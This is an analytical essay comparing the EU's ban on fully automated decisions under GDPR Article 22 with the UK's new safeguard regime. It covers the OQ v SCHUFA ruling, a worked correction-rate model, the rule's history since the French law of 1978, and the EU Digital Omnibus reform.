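# Prohibition versus procedural safeguards for high-stakes automated decisions

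## Bans, safeguards and how each deals with a wrong decision

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions about people. Banks use it to refuse loans, employers to sift applicants, and welfare agencies to check claims and look for fraud. Lawmakers have mostly regulated it in one of two ways. A ban forbids fully automated decisions on important matters, except in cases that the law lists. A safeguard regime permits them if the organisation tells the person about the decision, lets them challenge it and has a human review it on request. The European Union's ban is in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United Kingdom had the same ban until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced it with a safeguard regime, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

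### One refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients decide who gets a contract. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She went to court, and the German judges referred a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered it in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

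The judges read Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not the person invokes it. They also held that the score itself counts as the decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Scoring OQ was therefore unlawful unless one of three exceptions applied: the decision was necessary for a contract with her, a law authorised it, or she had explicitly consented. Even when an exception applies, she keeps the right to have a human intervene, to give her side and to contest the result. The ruling came five years after her complaint and addressed what Article 22 covers, but the court was not asked to decide whether she should have had the loan.

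Now suppose a lender's automated system refuses her a loan in Britain in December 2026. The law allows the system to do this immediately, unless the decision draws on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, for which restrictions remain. Once it has refused her, the lender must follow Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, suggests that a loan applicant might need to know which data the system processed, what period they covered and which risk factors it identified. The lender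 has a month to act on her request, and can take two more if the case is complex. If a false entry led to the refusal, she could in principle have a corrected decision by spring.

The exceptions to a ban make the two systems much more alike in practice than they look on paper. An Austrian firm, Unsere Wasserkraft, ran automated credit checks under the contract exception. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the firm argued that checking 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees, and the authorities accepted the argument. Eighteen is about right for 6,000 applications, but 10,000 would take 30. The ban does not stop such a system from refusing an applicant, who is left with the right to challenge the decision.

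That right can be of little use. *Fehlende Transparenz bei Kreditentscheidungen* (2025), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), includes a complaint from a person who reported a regular income and no debts. An automated system rejected their credit card application, and they asked for a personal review, as the rejection letter invited them to. The bank rejected them again without giving a reason and referred them to the branch. The branch also rejected them, and again referred them to the branch.

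### Before the decision and after it

A consequential decision, which statutes often call a significant decision, is one with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a decision about a job, loan, benefit, home or medical treatment. It is fully automated when no human takes a meaningful part in it. Meaningful human involvement requires a person who understands the case, weighs it and has the power to change the outcome. Someone who simply approves every output performs only nominal review, or rubber-stamping. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*).

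The timing of human review affects whether a decision counts as fully automated. If a loan officer properly weighs OQ's file before the refusal goes out, the decision is not fully automated, so neither the ban nor the safeguards apply. A review that starts only after OQ complains is itself one of the safeguards, and the original decision still counts as fully automated. The ICO calls participation before the decision "human involvement" and a fresh review afterwards "human intervention", and tells organisations not to confuse them. Spot checks by staff do not count as intervention either, because the affected person must initiate it.

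Firms have an incentive to add a human reviewer, because the special duties apply only to fully automated decisions. A firm with a reviewer need not give the customer notice, which means telling her that a machine made or shaped the decision and what she can do about it. Nor need it offer her the statutory route for asking someone to look at the decision again. If the reviewer simply approves whatever the machine decides and nobody finds out, the customer gets a machine's decision with fewer rights than if the firm had openly automated it.

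Official counts of automated decisions have the same problem. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) says that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported such decisions in 2024, rising to 10% among large firms. The regulator adds that many organisations describe their systems as decision support, and takes this as a sign that humans still play a part. But after talking to 30 employers for its own inquiry into recruitment, the ICO concluded that many employers that use automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

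### The correction rate

Safeguards put an error right only if several things happen in a row. The person has to receive a notice they can use. They have to act on it. The reviewer has to agree with them. If any step fails, the wrong decision stands, so the shares multiply:

C = n × c × r

Here C is the correction rate, the share of wrong decisions that the safeguards put right. The variable n is the share of wrongly refused people who receive a usable notice, c is the share of those people who challenge the refusal, and r is the share of their challenges that succeed.

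The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rates combine. A lender's automated system refuses 100,000 applications, and 5% of those refusals (5,000) are wrong. If 80% of the wrongly refused applicants get a usable notice (n = 0.8), 10% of those notified challenge the refusal (c = 0.1) and 60% of the challenges succeed (r = 0.6), then 4,000 applicants get a usable notice, 400 challenge and 240 win. The correction rate is 4.8%, and 4,760 wrong refusals remain.

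A perfect reviewer, with r at 1, would raise the number of corrected cases from 240 to only 400, because 90% of the people with a usable notice never ask for a review. If half of the people with a usable notice asked, the original reviewer would correct 1,200. Improving the quality of review therefore does little good while hardly anyone asks for one.

The example's figure of 0.8 for notice is probably too high, at least for German credit. In a telephone survey of 7,197 adults for vzbv, 101 had had an application for a loan or instalment purchase refused in the previous two years. Of these, 40% said they got no reason and another 24% got one they could not follow, so at most 36% had a reason they could use. The sample is small (the 40% could easily be off by nine or ten points), and it mixes human with machine refusals and right with wrong ones. With 0.36 in place of 0.8, the number of corrected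 cases in the example falls to 108.

A British scheme for small firms gives a rough idea of how often people challenge decisions and how often they succeed. Since April 2011, businesses whose bank refuses them credit have been able to appeal. *Small companies overturn 40 per cent of loan rejections* reports 2,177 appeals in the first year, 39.5% of them successful, but the Federation of Small Businesses complained that only a small percentage of companies appeal. After some 8,000 cases, the government and the scheme's independent reviewer both still thought too few firms knew about it, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Loosening the purse strings*.

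People read that 40% in opposite ways. In a Commons debate in June 2014, an MP quoted a letter in which a Treasury minister took the figure as proof that "the process works", but the MP was not persuaded (Parallel Parliament, 2014). A high success rate can mean that reviewers are diligent, but it can equally mean that the original decisions were poor or that only applicants with very strong cases appeal.

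The published success rate differs from r because people the bank correctly refused also appeal. If 600 of them joined the 400 in the example, and the reviewer rejected all 600 appeals, the published rate would be 24% while r stayed at 60%.

### The fair comparison

Under a ban, people decide the applications instead. They also make errors, and some of these remain uncorrected even though applicants can appeal. The 4,760 uncorrected errors therefore don't show that safeguards fail unless a ban would leave fewer. The table keeps the 100,000 refusals and the 4.8% correction rate and changes only who decides.

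| Who decides | Wrong refusals | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, wrong in 5% of refusals | 5,000 | 240 | 4,760 |
| Humans, wrong in 8% | 8,000 | 384 | 7,616 |
| Humans, wrong in 3% | 3,000 | 144 | 2,856 |
| Ban with wide exceptions: half machine at 5%, half humans at 3% | 4,000 | 192 | 3,808 |

The ban leaves 2,856 more errors than the machine with its weak safeguards if humans are wrong in 8% of refusals, and 1,904 fewer if they are wrong in 3%. With correction this weak, which option leaves fewer errors depends almost entirely on the error rate of the first decision. Safeguards alone would bring the machine level with the 3% human error rate only if the correction rate reached 43%. With n and r unchanged, about nine in ten people with a usable notice would have to challenge the decision.

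The last row deserves the most attention because it is closest to the ban as regulators have applied it. Exceptions leave some decisions to the machine, and the humans who make the rest often see the machine's score first. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people cannot reliably do the overseeing those policies expect. If that is right, the error rate of the human decisions moves towards the machine's, and the ban changes the overall error rate less than the table suggests.

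Using the same C for both regimes is also a simplification. Article 22 gives no right to challenge a decision that a human took, so a person refused by a loan officer depends on whatever other appeal exists. Banks offer some appeals. For example, Lloyds Bank's *Lending appeals* gives businesses 30 days from the refusal letter to appeal. If a lender has a good appeal route for human refusals and a poor one for machine refusals, the balance shifts towards the ban, but the reverse is just as possible.

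Nobody knows which row matches reality, partly because a bank that refuses someone never finds out whether they would have repaid. In *Mehr Teilhabe am Kreditmarkt ermöglichen*, Roggemann, Damar-Blanken and colleagues (2024) asked German lenders to estimate the share of their refusals that were unjustified. The average answer was 6.6%, and estimates given in interviews ranged from 0 to 30%. These figures are lenders' guesses about their own mistakes, in a study that SCHUFA paid for, and they do not separate human from machine decisions.

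Errors in the underlying records are easier to identify. iff's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024), which summarises the study, gives the typical example of a bill that the customer has already paid but that still appears as a default. SCHUFA told the researchers that 15% of the complaints it received about negative entries in 2023 were justified. That figure, like the success rate of appeals, covers only people who complained.

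### What the formula leaves out

C counts all corrected errors equally, however late the correction comes. A loan that arrives three months after the refusal may be useless to someone who needed it for a deposit on a flat. A successful challenge doesn't undo the harm done during the wait, such as losing the flat or taking a more expensive loan elsewhere. A human who decides carefully beforehand can prevent that harm, but a slow queue for human decisions makes everyone wait, including people a machine would have approved in seconds.

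The formula leaves out dignity. Some people object to a machine judging them even when it judges correctly. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of submissions on AI policy, includes one that claims an innate right to have a human take the final decision. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by algorithm dehumanising, but also cites scholars who doubt that the law should grant everyone a general right to a human decision. Someone who believes they have an innate right to a human decision would not be satisfied by a correction rate of 100%, or by nominal human review, so this argument supports only a ban under which humans really decide.

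Averages can also hide differences in who gets corrected. If the 5,000 wrong refusals are split equally between two groups, and 15% of the notified people in one group challenge the decision but only 5% in the other, the total is still 240 corrections, but 180 go to the first group and 60 to the second. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that people in precarious finances, people with certain disabilities and children may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. iff names young people and immigrants as the groups most exposed to unjustified refusals, often because they have no credit history.

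Automated decisions can also be wrong in the person's favour. A bank may approve a loan that the borrower cannot repay, for example, and the debt can ruin them. People rarely challenge approvals, so safeguards that rely on a challenge catch almost none of these errors. Under a ban, a human makes the decision and could at least notice the error.

The 4.8% figure omits one benefit of safeguards. A successful challenge can expose a fault that affects thousands of other cases, and an engineer can then fix the system for everyone. This is why the ICO advises organisations to analyse the outcomes of reviews, and the benefit depends entirely on someone doing so. If 240 successful challenges lead a lender to find the out-of-date data behind 2,000 of its errors, the 4.8% figure greatly understates what the safeguards achieved.

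### Erosion

The discussion so far describes a regime at one moment, but safeguards can also weaken over time. This erosion takes four forms.

Regulations can narrow what the safeguard covers. Article 22D of the UK GDPR lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a described kind of case does or does not involve meaningful human involvement, or that a kind of decision does or does not have a significant effect. A minister could use this to tighten or loosen the rules, but may not use the power over safeguards to amend Article 22C itself. If ministers loosen the rules, some decisions will no longer be covered, and the people concerned will lose the statutory right to notice.

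Understaffing weakens the right to challenge a decision without removing it. Challenges take longer, and reviewers miss more errors. On the Austrian figures, 18 employees can spend half an hour on each of 6,000 applications, but only 18 minutes on each if the number rises to 10,000 and no one is hired.

Even when there are plenty of reviewers, they can come to trust a system that is usually right and stop checking its decisions carefully. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and it lowers r in the formula.

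Avoidance happens when an organisation arranges its work so that the rule no longer seems to apply. It may add a nominal human reviewer or split the decision between two companies. SCHUFA told OQ that its clients took the actual decisions, an argument that would have had the same effect whatever its motive. The CJEU rejected that reading of Article 22 because it saw a risk of circumvention. Under that reading, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had built the score.

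A safeguard has eroded only if it used to work better than it does now. Suppose two lenders each correct 120 of 5,000 errors in the fifth year of a regime. One started at 240 and cut its review team, while the other never did better than 120. Only the first lender's safeguard has eroded. That lender needs to restore what it had, whereas the second needs a safeguard that works at all. The employers who did not realise they were taking automated decisions are like the second lender, because they had no safeguards to lose. The vzbv survey, taken in late 2024, has no earlier round to compare with, so it does not show whether German banks' safeguards have eroded or were always weak. British safeguards that look weak in December 2026, ten months after they took effect, have had little time to erode.

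To tell whether safeguards have weakened over time or were weak from the start, a regulator needs the same measurements from the first year onwards: how many people received a usable notice, how many challenged a decision, how many won, how many reviewers there were and how long they spent on each case. It also needs a count of the decisions that firms classify as human, because a sudden rise could be a sign that firms are avoiding the safeguards. A fall in the success rate of challenges could mean that reviewers have become less careful or that the automated system has improved. Testing reviewers every year on the same set of cases containing known errors would show which.

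The ICO already advises organisations to record how each review went and to monitor the results. These records cover only people who asked for a review, so they miss anyone who was wrongly refused and didn't ask. To estimate how many such people there are, someone has to decide a random sample of refusals again from scratch.

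## The European ban on fully automated decisions since 1978

France put the first ban on fully automated decisions into its data protection law of January 1978, when hardly any decisions were fully automated. The scandal behind the law was over SAFARI, a planned government database that would link all the state's records on each citizen under one identifying number, which a news report had revealed. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule from the French drafts to the GDPR and sets out the reasons that a Senate report gave in 1977. The senators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character and that officials would use the computer to escape responsibility, though they admitted that humans make mistakes too.

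### The French law of 1978

Article 2 treated courts more strictly than everyone else. A court decision that assessed a person's behaviour could not rest, even partly, on automated processing that defined their profile or personality. Authorities and private organisations could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis of their decision, so a bank could refuse a customer partly because of a personality score. Morocco and Senegal later copied this distinction between courts and other decision-makers.

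The government's 1976 draft covered only courts and public authorities. Parliament widened it substantially by adding private organisations, as Djeffal says, but also narrowed it. The draft applied to any automated processing of information, while the final law applied only to processing that produces a profile. A machine that measures one thing and applies a fixed rule arguably falls outside that wording. France began to process speeding offences automatically in 2003, with about 50 roadside radars. By 2017 it had some 4,500, which recorded over 17 million offences a year, according to Kayser-Bril in *France*, a survey of the country's automated systems. The 1978 law had no exceptions, but it covered much less than the unconditional ban on automated decision-making that he describes.

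### The Directive of 1995

Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler note in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2022) that France insisted on a similar rule in the EU's Data Protection Directive. The European Commission's first proposal, in 1990, stayed close to the French text. It gave people a right not to be subject to a public or private decision that assessed their conduct solely through automatic profiling, with no exceptions. The Commission was concerned about an imbalance of power, because someone whom an institution judges only by his "data shadow" cannot influence the decision.

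In 1992 the European Parliament proposed exceptions to the ban, including one for consent, and a right to learn the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result and to challenge them. These proposals changed the character of the rule by bringing notice and challenge, the core of a safeguard regime, into the negotiations three years before the ban became European law. The Commission's amended proposal later that year left out consent but kept exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises. It said that the safeguards for contracts "must include" a way for people to defend their point of view, but the final Directive gave this only as an example of a suitable safeguard.

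Article 15 of that Directive covered public and private decisions that had legal or significant effects and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Under the contract exception, a company owed a person no safeguards if it gave her the contract she had asked for, so a borrower had none to invoke when an automated system approved her for a loan she could not repay.

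By 1992 the Commission had a further reason for the rule. It wrote that the output of software has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias well, but it is a poor justification for Article 15, which applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If an official always followed the score, as the Commission feared, an employer or bank could still cite that official's involvement as proof that a human had decided.

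A directive takes effect through national laws, and governments interpreted this one differently. Thouvenin and colleagues report that Austria, Belgium, Finland and Germany enacted a general prohibition, the United Kingdom created a right to object, and Italy combined the two. The same automated refusal could therefore break German law immediately but British law only after the customer had objected.

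### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and binds lenders, employers and authorities directly. The European Parliament had wanted a tougher rule. Its 2014 draft would have prohibited basing profiling with legal or significant effects "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. The final compromise kept only "solely". Keeping "predominantly" would have made it much harder to avoid the rule by adding a reviewer who only glances at each score.

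Paragraph 1 states the general rule, which the CJEU divides into three conditions that must all be met. The organisation has taken a decision about someone, automated processing alone produced it, and the outcome either changes the person's legal position or affects them "similarly significantly". The recitals, which explain the regulation but are not binding, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The regulation drops the Directive's requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects. According to Djeffal, some German commentators would still read that requirement into the article, which would limit it to profiling. Scholars also disagree about whether a decision in the person's favour can count as significant.

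**Paragraph 2** lists the three exceptions from OQ's case: contract, authorising law and explicit consent.

The contract exception also covers decisions about people who have no contract yet, which Nišević, Sears and colleagues identify as a weakness in *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR*. Its reach therefore depends on what "necessary" means. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. But the authorities also accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a machine to sift them, so an organisation can meet the test through volume alone. The Austrian credit checker won with much the same argument.

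The GDPR brought back consent, which the Commission had kept out of the Directive. Nišević and colleagues doubt that consent protects people much, because people may not understand the consequences of agreeing even after a clear explanation.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees minimum rights, including the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision, only under the contract and consent exceptions. A law that authorises automated decisions must instead lay down "suitable measures", which Article 22(2) does not specify.

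Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, even where an exception applies. An automated system may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases only with suitable safeguards. A lender that relies on the contract exception because it has many applications to process must therefore also meet one of these conditions before its system can weigh an applicant's medical history.

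Article 22 contains safeguards as well as a ban. Once a lender qualifies for the contract exception, a refused applicant in Germany has much the same rights as one in Britain. But only the German lender must first show that automation is necessary, so how much protection the ban adds depends on how strictly regulators apply that test.

### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" these decisions, and lawyers argued for years over whether this forbids the decisions or only lets people refuse them. Suppose a lender qualifies for none of the exceptions and its system refuses 100,000 applications. If Article 22 is a prohibition, all 100,000 refusals are unlawful, and a regulator can fine the lender even if no applicant complains. If it is a right that people must invoke, humans have to decide only the cases of applicants who object. At the earlier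 example's invented rates, 80% of applicants get a usable notice and 10% of those act on it, so humans would decide 8,000 cases and the other 92,000 refusals would be lawful.

Reading Article 22 as a right would therefore make the ban work much like a safeguard regime, since it too would depend on notice and on people's willingness to act. Mike (2026) objects in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the burden would fall on those least able to carry it. But when a lender qualifies for an exception, the applicant gets the same safeguards on either reading.

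In draft guidelines in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted the GDPR's article on automated decisions as a prohibition. Industry lawyers protested. Meyer, in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, quotes Eduardo Ustaran, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, who warned of problems in education, finance, health and housing and thought the guidelines would effectively outlaw automated price differences between customers. Another lawyer, Elle Todd, pointed out that the British regulator treated the article as a right, which is unsurprising because British law had given people a right to object since the Directive. The authorities kept their interpretation in the final guidelines of February 2018.

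Tosoni (2021), in *The right to object to automated individual decisions*, concluded that people may exercise the right at their discretion and that the article contains no general ban. Thouvenin and colleagues agreed, although two of them had supported the prohibition reading in a 2018 article. Apart from the wording, their side relied on two main arguments:

- Article 22 stands in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals. Where the GDPR bans something, as with sensitive data in Article 9, it says that the processing "shall be prohibited".
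- The GDPR obliges organisations to tell people about the automated decisions "referred to in" paragraph 1. It would be odd to require notice of something that the same paragraph forbids.

Most scholars argued that if people had to invoke the right, the exception for explicit consent would have no purpose, because anyone happy with an automated decision could just not invoke it. This argument is harder to answer, and Thouvenin and colleagues themselves call it powerful. The point about notice is weaker, because the duty to give notice makes sense for the decisions that the exceptions allow. They reply that the drafters should then have referred to paragraph 2, but they also complain that the article is badly drafted, so a misplaced cross-reference proves little.

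Supporters of a prohibition also pointed to the EU's parallel directive for police and criminal justice, which explicitly requires governments to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them. This may show that lawmakers wanted the same rule everywhere, but it may also show that they knew how to write a prohibition and did not write one in Article 22. The CJEU settled the question in favour of prohibition in OQ's case in 2023.

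### Laws that let the state automate

Because a national law can authorise fully automated decisions, governments can lift the ban for their own offices. France and Germany have both done so, with different limits.

France amended its 1978 law in June 2018. Senator Joissains (2018), in *Amendement n° COM-60*, had persuaded the Senate's law committee to forbid any court decision based on profiling. The final law kept a narrower ban for courts, close to the 1978 one, and let authorities make individual administrative decisions by machine alone, under conditions developed in a series of amendments. One in the Assemblée nationale excluded sensitive data. Another, the government's proposal, Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10*, made a decision void if it did not state explicitly that an algorithm had produced it. According to data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*,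 official guidance for authorities, this penalty has applied since 1 July 2020. The guidance counts even an Excel spreadsheet as algorithmic processing, so ordinary software is enough to trigger the notice duty.

Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale required the authority to be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the system handled their case. Its sponsors wanted to stop authorities from making decisions with algorithms they no longer control, and gave deep learning as an example. The law also bars fully automated decisions on administrative appeals, so a human must be involved in deciding an appeal against an automated decision.

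Senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, which upheld this part of it in June 2018. According to Kayser-Bril's summary of the ruling, an authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if it cannot fully explain the algorithm to the person concerned, for instance because the algorithm is secret. (He attributes the ruling to a different court, the Conseil d'État.) The Conseil constitutionnel also ruled out algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval.

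Germany passed its rules in 2016, while the Directive was still in force, and restricted the kind of decision rather than the kind of algorithm. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgement, so that the law dictates the result once the facts are known. The Social Code has a looser rule for benefits, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, even if the decision involves discretion.

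The Tax Code likewise lets a tax office assess tax by machine unless there is a reason to involve an official. Taxpayers can supply one by writing in a free-text field on the return. Software also picks out risky returns for officials to check, and the code requires the tax office to add a random selection of cases. Random checks can find errors that nobody complained about, which Article 22's own safeguards cannot do. However, the code keeps the details of the risk software confidential. Djeffal defends this because fraudsters could otherwise learn to evade the software, and he suggests that independent oversight may protect people better than an explanation in such cases.

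On paper, both countries' laws are stricter in some respects than the minimum rights in paragraph 3. A lender that uses the contract exception may automate discretionary decisions, and the GDPR does not void a refusal if the lender forgets the notice.

### How far the ban restrained anyone

Courts had few chances to apply the ban. The CJEU never interpreted Article 15 in the two decades that the Directive governed national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the German version in 2014, in a dispute about a SCHUFA score, and held that the rule covers a score only if the lender bases its decision on the score alone, without further examination. That left scoring companies largely outside the ban until the CJEU took a broader view in 2023.

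The GDPR did not change this quickly. In 2022 Thouvenin and colleagues knew of only three courts, one Austrian and two Dutch, that had said whether Article 22 is a prohibition. All three said it is, without explaining why. The Austrian court said so in passing, in a case about software for assessing jobseekers, which it considered mere decision support. Only the Amsterdam court found that Article 22 covered the system in its case, which the taxi platform Ola used to dock drivers' pay for invalid rides.

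A shortage of cases could mean that organisations obeyed the ban, and France offers some support for this. According to Kayser-Bril, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, prevented lenders from fully automating credit scoring, and in one ruling required a manual check before a company put someone on a list of bad payers. He also says that France forbids the sale of individual credit scores. These restrictions are the clearest sign that the ban changed what private companies did. But companies sell scoring software to French lenders, and he found no journalistic or parliamentary work on how lenders use it, so it is unknown how carefully their staff look at the scores.

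Elsewhere in France the rules had less effect. According to the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil d'État had recommended making the ban effective by confirming that human involvement must be real and not merely formal. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 relied on transparency instead, and authorities largely ignored it. Kayser-Bril reports that a year after the duty to disclose algorithms took effect in September 2017, journalists could find no case in which an authority had complied. The law that set up Parcoursup, the national university admissions platform, exempted it from the duty.

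Few people went to court over any of this. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), an empirical study of French practice, finds the small number of cases surprising, given how many decisions authorities now automate and how many rules govern them. A lack of automation therefore cannot explain why there are so few cases, at least in France. The study describes a lawsuit by several associations against the family benefit offices' risk scores as exceptional.

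The ban seems to have restrained governments more than companies, mostly when they legislated. A French or German authority that wanted to automate needed a law, and to get one it had to accept limits on sensitive data, discretion or secret algorithms. A private lender only had to argue that automation was necessary for its contracts, or have an employee approve the result, and until 2023 it seldom risked having a court examine either claim.

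## The move from bans to safeguards

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. As a result, a British lender no longer has to argue that automation is necessary for its contracts. The act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Most of its data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the government's guidance on bringing it into force, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*.

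### What British organisations may now automate

For ordinary personal data, the new articles drop the old list of three exceptions (contract, law and consent). An organisation still needs one of the legal grounds that the UK GDPR requires for any use of personal data, but it can now choose almost any of them. That includes its own "legitimate interests", which could not justify a fully automated decision under the ban. Article 22B excludes one ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which the same act created for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting children. An organisation that relies on this ground does not have to weigh its interest against the person's, which may be why Parliament excluded it.

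Lenders and employers gain least, because many of them could already use the contract exception. The change matters more to organisations that have no contract with the person and do not expect one. For example, a company that keeps a list of suspected fraudsters for other firms can now rely on its legitimate interests to add names automatically. Public authorities also gain, because they no longer need a law that authorises the automation. That requirement held back French and German authorities.

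In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards (information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome) for every significant decision that a machine takes alone. This is wider than the EU's guarantee, which secures a minimum set of rights only where the organisation relies on a contract or consent. If an automated system stops a British claimant's benefit, the claimant now has the same four rights as a refused borrower. A borrower approved for a loan she cannot repay also has these rights, though she is unlikely to use them. Article 22C sets no deadline and does not mention reasons, so the value of these rights depends heavily on the ICO and on any regulations ministers make.

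A ban survives for sensitive data. A machine may not take a significant decision alone if the decision draws even partly on data such as health, ethnicity or religion, unless one of two conditions holds:

- The decision rests entirely on processing to which the person has explicitly consented.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with her, or a law requires or authorises it, and in either case the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

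Read literally, the consent condition is stricter than its EU counterpart. Suppose a lender has an applicant's explicit consent to use her medical history but gets the rest of her data from a credit reference agency without asking for her consent. In the EU, the contract exception could cover the decision and her consent could cover the medical data. In Britain, the decision would not rest entirely on processing she had agreed to, so the lender would need a public-interest ground or would have to involve a human in the decision.

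The police have their own version of these rules, which covers only adverse decisions. They may withhold all four safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect would prejudice an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This review happens even if the person isn't told about the decision and doesn't challenge it, so the share of errors corrected equals the share the reviewer catches. That could make it the most effective safeguard in the act. But a reviewer who hears nothing from the person has only the file that led to the machine's error.

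The intelligence services still operate under the older kind of rule, which gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But that right no longer applies if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

### What ministers can redefine

Parliament can approve or reject the Secretary of State's regulations under Article 22D but cannot amend them. The minister can use the regulations to tighten the safeguards but not to weaken them. She can require further measures, specify how and when organisations must provide the existing ones, or rule that a practice does not satisfy them, such as posting the notice on a web page that nobody visits.

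She can loosen the definitions as well as tighten them, by declaring that a kind of decision has no "similarly significant" effect. This power covers refused loans and rejected job applications, which usually leave a person's legal position unchanged and count as significant only because their effects are similarly serious. It does not cover decisions with a legal effect, such as stopping a benefit to which someone is entitled. A loose definition is therefore a greater risk to customers and job applicants than to benefit claimants, and the old ban also protected customers and job applicants less.

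### The European Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed a smaller change on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, kept the wording in its first compromise draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Under that text, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only where the contract, law or consent exception applies. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from the general ban.

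The new sentence changes less than it appears to, because a rule that permits something only in three cases forbids it in all others, and the three cases would have stayed the same. The Commission's wording might even have strengthened the ban in one respect. It no longer mentions a right that people could choose whether to invoke, which would have supported the CJEU's reading of the article as a prohibition.

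The important change was in the contract exception. Under the Commission's text, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could take the decision. The data protection authorities' guidelines are stricter because the test is whether a less intrusive method would do, and the obvious alternative is a human decision. The Commission's explanatory recital limits the comparison to automated systems. If several are equally effective, the firm should use the less intrusive one.

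This would have made little difference for large firms, since the Austrian credit checker had already won its case on the volume of its decisions. A smaller lender with 200 applications a month could check them at half an hour each in about 100 staff hours, less than one full-time job. It would struggle to show that automation was necessary under the guidelines, but the Commission's text would have let it automate anyway. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to this part of the proposal in particular, warning that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

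### The Council's mandate and Parliament's delay

The governments restored the ban but kept much of the relaxation. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the February compromise because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. In April the presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings, explained its second draft in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The draft met several governments' demand for a text that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The draft mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), brings back the phrase "the right not to be subject to", but its recital 38 still lets a firm automate a decision that a human could take.

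Recitals are not binding, so a judge could still rule that the lender with 200 applications did not need to automate its decisions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports reform but criticises this way of drafting across the whole package. He complains that the Council cuts the statute, expands the recitals and leaves more of the interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. His criticism is fair for Article 22, because a firm that relies on recital 38 gets some support but still cannot be sure how a regulator will read "necessary".

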